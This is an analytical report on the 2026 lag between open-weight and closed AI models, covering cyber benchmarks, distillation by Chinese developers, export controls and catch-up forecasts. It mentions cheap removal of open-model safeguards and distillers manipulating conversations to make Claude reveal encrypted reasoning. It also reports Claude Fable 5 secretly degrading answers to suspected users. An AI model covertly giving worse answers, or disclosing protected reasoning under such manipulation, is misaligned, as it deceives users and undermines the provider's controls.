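The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

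CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6. Its overall ability was closer to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai itself had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding benchmarks. Together, these measurements give very different lags for the same two models:

| Measurement | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
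|---|---|---|
| Developer's own comparison | 2 months | 2 months or less |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber skills | – | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | over 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |

For both models, the lag is shortest on tests the developer chose and much longer on tests that are private or involve long tasks. The lag varies more between tests than between the two models.

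All these figures describe the day a strong follower came out, when the lag is at its lowest. The lag then grows by a day each day until the next such release. On 15 June 2026, the better of the two open-weight models on AISI's short tasks was still DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched a closed model nearly seven months old. GLM-5.2 came out the next day, and the lag fell to just over four months. An average over time, such as Epoch AI's, better reflects the usual lag.

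### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which seemed to have almost closed the gap. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Until then, policymakers had relied on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 writes that the American models Kimi K3 appeared to match were only 7 to 49 days older, but argues that the benchmark results are misleading if taken at face value.

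The cyber results support that argument. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the attack "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in about 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

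The joint assessment doesn't estimate the lag in months, but a rough estimate is possible from Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which uses a set of long cyber tasks called CyScenarioBench. Every publicly tested model scored zero on these tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first ones in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done so too. That suggests a lag of around half a year for a first success, with the closed models still well ahead on the hardest tasks.

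Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Measuring the lag to the release of the weights rather than to the announcement therefore adds half a month, a noticeable share of a four-month lead. In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

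GLM-5.3 also gives early evidence of how long followers take to match a new capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month figure didn't predict whether open-weight models could repeat that jump. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", and they name GLM-5.3. By that account the lead lasted between four and five months. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a policy interest in the matter, and a model can have the same kind of ability without being equally good at it.

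Epoch AI's cyber index gives a longer lag. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3, released in August, matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. That was January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right if GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks but succeeds less often or on easier targets. In that case, the forward-looking lag behind Mythos Preview had not ended when GLM-5.3 came out.

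### Models that fit on a consumer graphics card

The best open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips. People who want to run a model at home have to use a smaller one and wait longer for the same capabilities. Epoch AI has found that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August 2026, did better on the Intelligence Index. It is small enough to fit on a high-end consumer graphics card at four bits per parameter. It matched the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2, a level that closed models first reached in March with GPT-5.4, so it lagged by about five months. Its real lag is probably longer, because public benchmarks understate lags and small models recall fewer facts than large ones.

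### Hosting, prompting and safeguards

Some errors make followers look worse than they are. Many testers pay a hosting company to run open-weight models, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores unnoticed. This matters most for private benchmarks, because testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid sending them to the Chinese developer's own service. To avoid this problem, CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on servers it controlled and checked that it could reproduce the developers' published scores. It still found lags of eight and six months, so bad hosting can't explain most of the gap.

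Testers may also fail to get a model's best performance. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the closed models for its capability tests, to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers get the safeguarded versions, which may refuse to help with an attack. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. For someone who wants to misuse a model, an open-weight one can be more useful than a closed one that is months ahead, which comparisons of raw ability don't show.

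### Models the public cannot use

The largest error goes the other way. Every lag above counts from the date on which a closed model became public or from its public scores, and developers often have a model for some time before that. If the leader keeps a finished model to itself for a time h_L, and the follower does so for h_F, then

true lead = public lag + h_L − h_F.

If a follower releases a matching model four months after the leader, and the leader waited three months to release its finished model while the follower waited two weeks, the true lead is six and a half months.

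The choice of starting date can change the measured lag by months, as it does for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the first open-weight model to score higher than o3 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, just over nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. The version shown in December may have differed from the one released, so 13 months is an upper estimate for this pair. However, OpenAI must also have had the model for some time before announcing it.

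Developers hold back models for commercial and competitive reasons as well as for safety, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too short. Mythos Preview is the clearest case because outsiders have tested it. Anthropic gave access only to selected cyber defenders, but CAISI included the model in its comparison with GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, and 57% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed GPT-5.5 by 20 percentage points and Mythos Preview by 36.

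## How followers catch up, and what slows them

To match a leading model, a follower has to find out which methods produced it and then get the chips, data and staff to apply them. Followers can take several shortcuts, but these narrow the gap only if they help followers more than they help the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. If a shortcut reduces both sides' compute needs by the same factor, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

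### Learning what works

Some methods spread because their inventors publish them. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1. One version started as a model trained only to predict text, and learned to reason only through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Microsoft has since trained a model in much the same way, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra. Nobody has measured how many months DeepSeek's paper saved other developers. In Patel and Han's controlled test, published training recipes as a whole reduced the compute needed by only about 1.2-fold a year. The leaders also read these papers, so publication does little to narrow the gap.

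A follower can also gain from knowing that something is possible. In late 2020 DeepMind showed its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than its competitors. About seven months later a small academic team had a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It averaged 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates RoseTTAFold took about half the training compute. The academics knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the details, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold came out.

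Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, speculatively, o1's at 4 × 10^25. Epoch has also heard second-hand that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Neither interval includes the time OpenAI had the method before announcing it.

People take methods with them when they change employer. Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded the French company Mistral in spring 2023, and it released its first open-weight model that September. It is unknown how much time such moves save, and they don't clearly favour followers. Epoch AI points out that researchers also move from poorer organisations to richer ones, which pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek,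 about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living.

### Open weights and theft

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can immediately use its abilities. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026. The American company Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to begin post-training its own model, Inkling. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

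A follower could steal a closed model's weights and avoid the cost of training it. The best-documented theft case involved know-how rather than weights. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In the nearest public case involving weights, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta released it to approved researchers in February 2023. There is no public estimate of how much either incident helped a competitor.

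### What distillation transfers

To distil a model (the "teacher"), a follower sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. Distillation originally meant training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so followers usually train on text, preferably including the teacher's reasoning.

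A small amount of text can transfer a lot of capability. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, several based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using about 800,000 examples. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, those examples total about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 18 trillion Alibaba used to train its largest Qwen2.5 model.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
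|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 70% | 94% | 59% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 29% | 84% | 34% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but scores little better on GPQA Diamond than the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score by a factor of several, and for a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more. Because the savings differ so much between benchmarks, they are a poor measure of a model's general ability.

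There is less evidence on how much distillation helps with general ability. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. From such cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

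A student model learns, in part, a way of working. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that much of the improvement in reasoning comes from copying the teacher's style. Copying style can still raise scores a great deal. The student learns much less of the teacher's factual knowledge, because a small model can store few facts.

Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The model has to make these attempts itself, and producing them takes most of the compute. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, describes distillation as a starting point. A developer trains the model on perhaps a million good answers to give it an initial grasp of a new subject, then has a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning ahead.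 Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and he expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning.

### What the leading companies have reported

In February 2026 Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. In a June letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of doing the same with almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

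| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewordings |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Claude's capabilities in general |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how the company traced the first three campaigns. Some account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other data led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Resellers spread the traffic over many accounts and mixed it with ordinary requests, and one ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. SiliconANGLE (2026)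 reported that OpenAI had made similar accusations in a memo to Congress that month.

Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve post-training noticeably; the equivalent dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's campaign produced roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens in six weeks.

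American security agencies think distillation matters much more. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named the four companies above, plus StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The advisory is strong evidence that the campaigns took place but weak evidence of how much they helped, because it doesn't compare models trained with and without the data. Its dates are also unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7 and most of the other models listed, so only later versions of R1 could have been trained on their outputs.

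Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build it (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*), and the agencies repeated the charge. Fable 5 came out five weeks before Kimi K3, and Lambert thinks it probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Five weeks would be enough time for Moonshot to add some of Fable 5's answers at a late stage, but hardly enough to redo the long training that follows.

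Followers would also have alternatives if they lost access to leading companies' models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that Chinese companies could pay experts to write out solutions, as American companies already do, and that they distil because it is cheaper. Interconnected, a technology blog, expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback that would hurt small independent companies more than large ones. Zyphra distils other companies' models itself, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so neither is neutral. Distillation most likely saves followers months when they enter a subject in which the leader is far ahead, and less time where they already have working reinforcement learning.

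### Measures against distillation in 2026

A model's reasoning is the most valuable text to train on, so the leading companies hide it or show only a summary. In experiments for *The Distillation Game* (2026), student models trained on summaries from commercial models still recovered a fair amount of ability.

Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and returns it to the customer's program, which sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue its work. Distillers found that if they edited the earlier part of the conversation, they could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the fix, which checks that the reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it and otherwise returns an error. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts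 created since 31 August 2026. Honest customers may need to rewrite programs that shorten long conversations to save money.

When Claude Fable 5 launched, it gave weaker answers to users whom Anthropic's systems suspected of distillation, without telling them. After protests the company apologised, and it now openly passes such requests to the older Opus 4.8, WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June. Three months later the security agencies recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, much the same method that Anthropic had abandoned.

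Government action has mostly consisted of plans. On 22 April a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had extracted American models, and would require it to publish a list of them. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to listed organisations. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. The next day the White House promised to share information with AI companies and to consider ways of holding foreign distillers to account.

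Congress still hadn't passed the act by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation by October. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons. That month members of both parties proposed a narrower bill that would have the government write guidance on distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

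Competition law is another obstacle. A company that bans a network of fake accounts would like to warn its rivals, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust rules has limited such exchanges. It proposes that the antitrust authorities issue a joint statement like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014.

Lambert doubts that any of this can stop distillation as long as companies sell access to their best models, and he expects them to keep doing so. Open-weight models make distillation even harder to stop, because anyone can distil them without an account.

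### Compute, export controls and the cost of experiments

Followers can copy a method much more easily than they can acquire compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together. China's largest data centres are small compared with American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre.

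A follower needs much of this compute even if it knows what to do. Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps improving during that time. Followers still need to run experiments when they copy, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Published descriptions leave out many details, and a method that works on one company's data and chips may fail on another's. Some methods also save more compute in larger runs, which favours the leader.

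The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Lambert's account suggests that the restrictions are having an effect, since some Chinese companies have more money for research than they can spend on chips. Buying answers from an American model gives them more compute, and getting round a ban on an online service is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for controls, because doing it at scale requires advanced chips. In its June letter, it asked Congress to limit China's access to American computing power, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune* that month that the existing controls didn't cover distillation.

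Despite export controls, Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services. Epoch AI still thinks the gap between the US and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and because China can't expand its own chip production quickly. After that, Chinese chip makers might catch up. Leaders could also pull further ahead if they use their best models to speed up their own research.

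Secrecy also slows followers, mostly by delaying when they can start. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Nobody outside OpenAI could distil the model during those seven months. But a company that holds back its best model gives up the revenue from selling it, and if it announces the model, its rivals learn that the capability is achievable.

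### Does the gap move in cycles?

Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to compute. In its data the capability gap has stayed roughly constant, which it tentatively explains by a compute ratio that hasn't changed much either. Cloutier and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis instead describe a cycle in which a leading developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead. The others then work out what it did, copy it and close the gap until the next new method reopens it.

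One study divides the history of language models into three periods and chooses benchmarks typical of each. For each period, it averages the scores and measures how long an open-weight model took to match the first leading closed model.

| Period | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
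| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The time followers take to catch up roughly halves from one period to the next, but the trend is fragile because it rests on three cases. In the agent period, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept its lead over open-weight models for six months. In the early period, DeepSeek V3 came within about a point of GPT-4o after seven months, less than half the 17 months in the table. Cloutier and colleagues also use mostly public benchmarks, which followers can train for. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, yet they prefer Fable 5 for their own work. On private tests, the lag has lengthened since early 2025. Another halving would bring the catch-up time to 2.4 months, less than a training run takes.

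The cycle is better supported than the halving. The cycle explains why the lag was so short just after R1 and why open-weight models took so long to match GPT-5's jump. It also fits Epoch AI's view that compute matters, since OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of it, developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Compute may largely determine who opens the next gap, while how long the gap stays wide depends on how hard the method is to copy.

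### Copying in older industries

Long before AI, economists measured how fast rivals copy one another. Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American manufacturers how soon competitors learned about their new products and processes. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he reported that competitors typically knew of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the result worked within about a year. Processes leaked a little more slowly than products. The channels included staff who changed jobs, conferences, suppliers and reverse engineering.

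AI methods seem to spread faster, judging by the four months between o1 and R1. But the comparison makes AI look faster than it is, because that interval starts with a public announcement. The intervals also end at different points, since Mansfield's firms reported when rivals had the information, which is earlier than when rivals had a working copy.

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) compared the cost of imitating 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery with the cost of developing them, counting everything from research and prototypes to factory equipment and the start of marketing. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as innovation and took 70% as long. In about half the cases, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation, and in about one in seven it cost at least as much. Competitors had imitated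 about 60% of the patented products within four years.

By that standard, AI looks very cheap to copy. RoseTTAFold took about half of AlphaFold 2's compute, and R1 perhaps a tenth of o1's. However, these figures cover only the final training run, and the o1 figure is a guess. If a follower spends more on experiments than on final runs, as MiniMax and Zhipu do, the ratio for the whole project is higher. A model that matches another's benchmark score may also be worse at tasks the benchmark leaves out, whereas a copied drug has to be the same substance as the original.

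Experience is harder to copy than a design. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimated how much of it spreads between firms, using quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of DRAM memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. A firm learned three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one. But in an industry of ten equal firms, the nine others would together contribute three times as much to a firm's learning as its own production. Firms learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones.

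Experience with one generation of chips helped measurably with the next in only two of the seven cases. A new generation therefore erased much of a leader's advantage, whereas a new method creates an advantage in the cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe. AI developers also learn mainly from research rather than from producing more answers with their models, so the threefold ratio may not apply to AI. The finding about countries applies least, because Japanese and American chip makers didn't face anything like today's limits on what Chinese developers can buy.

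## Forecasting how long a lead will last

A follower with less compute than the leader can eventually reach the leader's level, because the follower's compute budget grows while the compute needed falls. The two rates are enough for a rough forecast of how long this will take.

### When the follower can afford the run

Suppose the leader trained its model with compute X and the follower can afford X/k today. If the follower's budget grows g-fold a year, after t years it can afford (X/k) × g^t. If the compute needed to match the leader's model falls r-fold a year, a matching run then takes X × r^(−t). The wait ends when the two are equal:

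(X/k) × g^t = X × r^(−t).

X cancels, which leaves (r × g)^t = k. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln k ÷ (ln r + ln g).

With k = 10, r = 20 and g = 3, the wait is 2.30 ÷ (3.00 + 1.10) = 0.56 years, or just under seven months. The tenfold compute gap is Epoch AI's rough figure for companies trying to keep up with the leaders. The table uses three values of r: the standard 3-fold estimate of frontier efficiency, Scher's overall judgement of 20-fold for catch-up efficiency, and his weighted mean of about 60-fold.

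| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | k = 10, g = 3 | k = 100, g = 3 | k = 10, budget frozen (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| 20-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 11 months | 7 months |

The wait depends on the logarithms of the inputs, so large errors in the inputs cause proportionally smaller errors in the wait. Scher's 80% interval for r runs from 2-fold to 200-fold, but for k = 10 and g = 3 the wait only falls from 15 months to 4 months across that interval.

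Limits on a follower's chips delay it much less when methods improve quickly. Freezing the follower's budget doubles the wait if r is 3 but adds under three months if r is 20. Halving its compute adds nearly four months if r is 3 and two months if r is 20. These figures may understate the effect of chip controls, because a follower short of chips also runs fewer experiments and may be slower to adopt new methods.

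### Against the measured lags

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four to eight months on most measures, so the 13-month forecast looks too long and the other two look about right. But nearly all of those measured lags are backward-looking, while the formula gives the forward-looking lag.

scaling01 estimated both in July 2026. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was level with closed models that were 4.4 to 5.3 months old. The forward-looking estimate concerned Claude Mythos Preview, whose ECI score scaling01 put at about 161 by converting Anthropic's own version of the index. A trend line through the best Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. Separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, after a little under nine months. These are straight lines through a few points, and their 90% intervals together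 run from under 7 to over 14 months.

With k = 10 and g = 3, a wait of 8.6 to 11 months implies an r between 4 and 8, well below Scher's 16-fold median and 20-fold judgement. But the formula leaves no time for the training run itself. Subtracting the roughly three months that Epoch AI allows for a run leaves 5.6 to 8 months, which implies an r between 11 and 48, a range that includes both of Scher's figures. The measured lags therefore fit either a slow spread of methods or a fast spread plus a fixed delay. The difference matters for forecasts because a fixed delay would keep the lead at three months or more however fast methods improved.

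The formula also assumes that the follower knows the best available methods. Google is a useful test because it has plenty of compute, so k is close to 1 and the predicted wait is close to zero. Yet Albergotti (2026), in *Google doesn't need the LLM crown*, judged in August that its best models were six months behind on coding and that talent was leaving. Google's new model then scored 53 on the Intelligence Index on 30 September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It was Google's first closed model above its cheaper Flash class in more than seven months, and it scored 23 points higher than the previous one. Since Google was not short of compute, the delay and sudden recovery probably came from know-how, priorities and the timing of a single large release, which the formula leaves out.

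The forecast also uses a single figure, X, for the leader's compute. If the leader trained wastefully, as xAI may have done with Grok 3, a follower needs less than X from the start, and the wait is shorter than forecast. But X leaves out the compute used for experiments, and if the leader's advantage in that is larger than its advantage in training runs, the wait is longer. A seven-month forecast could therefore come true because these errors cancelled out.

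### Why a leader can stay ahead while its abilities spread

The formula treats the leader's level as fixed, although the leader keeps improving. Pilz and colleagues describe both movements with one function. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations of compute, where f_h depends on how good chips are, and better algorithms turn those operations into more performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

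Both functions rise over time, which has two effects. Reaching a given performance costs less (the access effect), so followers catch up to the leader's old level. A given investment also yields higher performance (the performance effect), so the leader moves beyond that level.

Their example has three kinds of developer: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. All three improve, but the large investor reaches a new ability first, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor is well beyond it. In the basic version, budgets stay constant, everyone has the same methods, and nobody uses a model they didn't train.

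Suppose the company has a hundredth of the leader's budget and the individual a hundred-thousandth. Suppose also that budgets stay flat in dollars while compute per dollar doubles every two years, so g is 1.4. With r = 20, the lag formula gives a wait of 17 months for the company and 41 months for the individual. If frontier efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the leader's effective compute grows about 145-fold during those 41 months with no increase in spending.

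The individual's wait could be far longer, because small training runs gain less from new methods. At the rate Forethought gives for runs of 10^18 FLOP, about 1.9-fold a year, the individual would wait nearly 12 years. But an individual who can download a model instead of training one waits only until a developer with the capability publishes its model's weights. In the example, the mid-sized company could do that after 17 months.

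The leaders' budgets also grow. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026, which gives them more money for compute. If the leader's compute quadruples in a year while the follower's triples, a tenfold gap becomes 13-fold. With r = 20, that lengthens the follower's next wait by less than a month, so faster spending does more to raise the frontier than to delay others from matching what the leader has already done.

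The leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement is now of little use. Once a field reaches this point, Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up, although the first company may keep its customers through habit or because its model is built into other products.

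### Absolute and relative dangers

Whether a lasting lead protects anyone depends on the kind of danger. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be dangerous once it reached a certain level of ability, even if much better models existed elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein predictor might still not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. For this kind of danger, all that matters is how long it takes people who would misuse a model to get one at that level, and the leader's further progress doesn't lengthen that time.

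In codebreaking, too, a lead is useful only as time to replace vulnerable codes, because a stronger model can't make a broken code secret again. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported on 3 December that American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz didn't yet have the full picture, but warned that AI would gain abilities nobody had listed in advance, and that some could be terrifying if closed American models had no large lead.

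Other dangers depend on one side being ahead of another. In stock trading, a slightly faster program can take most of the profit, and in court a lawyer only has to out-argue the other side. Pilz and colleagues call this zero-sum competition. In such fields, a persistent lead keeps its value even after the follower matches all of the leader's earlier capabilities.

Hacking belongs partly in each group. Kimi K3 was better at exploiting browser flaws than GLM-5.2 had been a month earlier, but it never gained full control, as the strongest closed models often did. A software company that uses the stronger models to find and repair its flaws first can stay ahead of attackers with the weaker ones, and it can also run many more copies of its models. A hospital that installs updates a year late can't stay ahead this way, and the danger it faces depends on the attackers' absolute capability, since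 they only have to beat last year's defences.

### When AI speeds up the leader's own research

Everything so far assumes that the frontier keeps moving at its old pace. In November 2026 METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, published evidence that this has changed at Anthropic. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

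In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and that they found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

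Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other AI developers move faster. The redactions are an attempt to keep a lead, and they make it hard to know how much METR relied on the index scores. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looks only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that nothing else has changed. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

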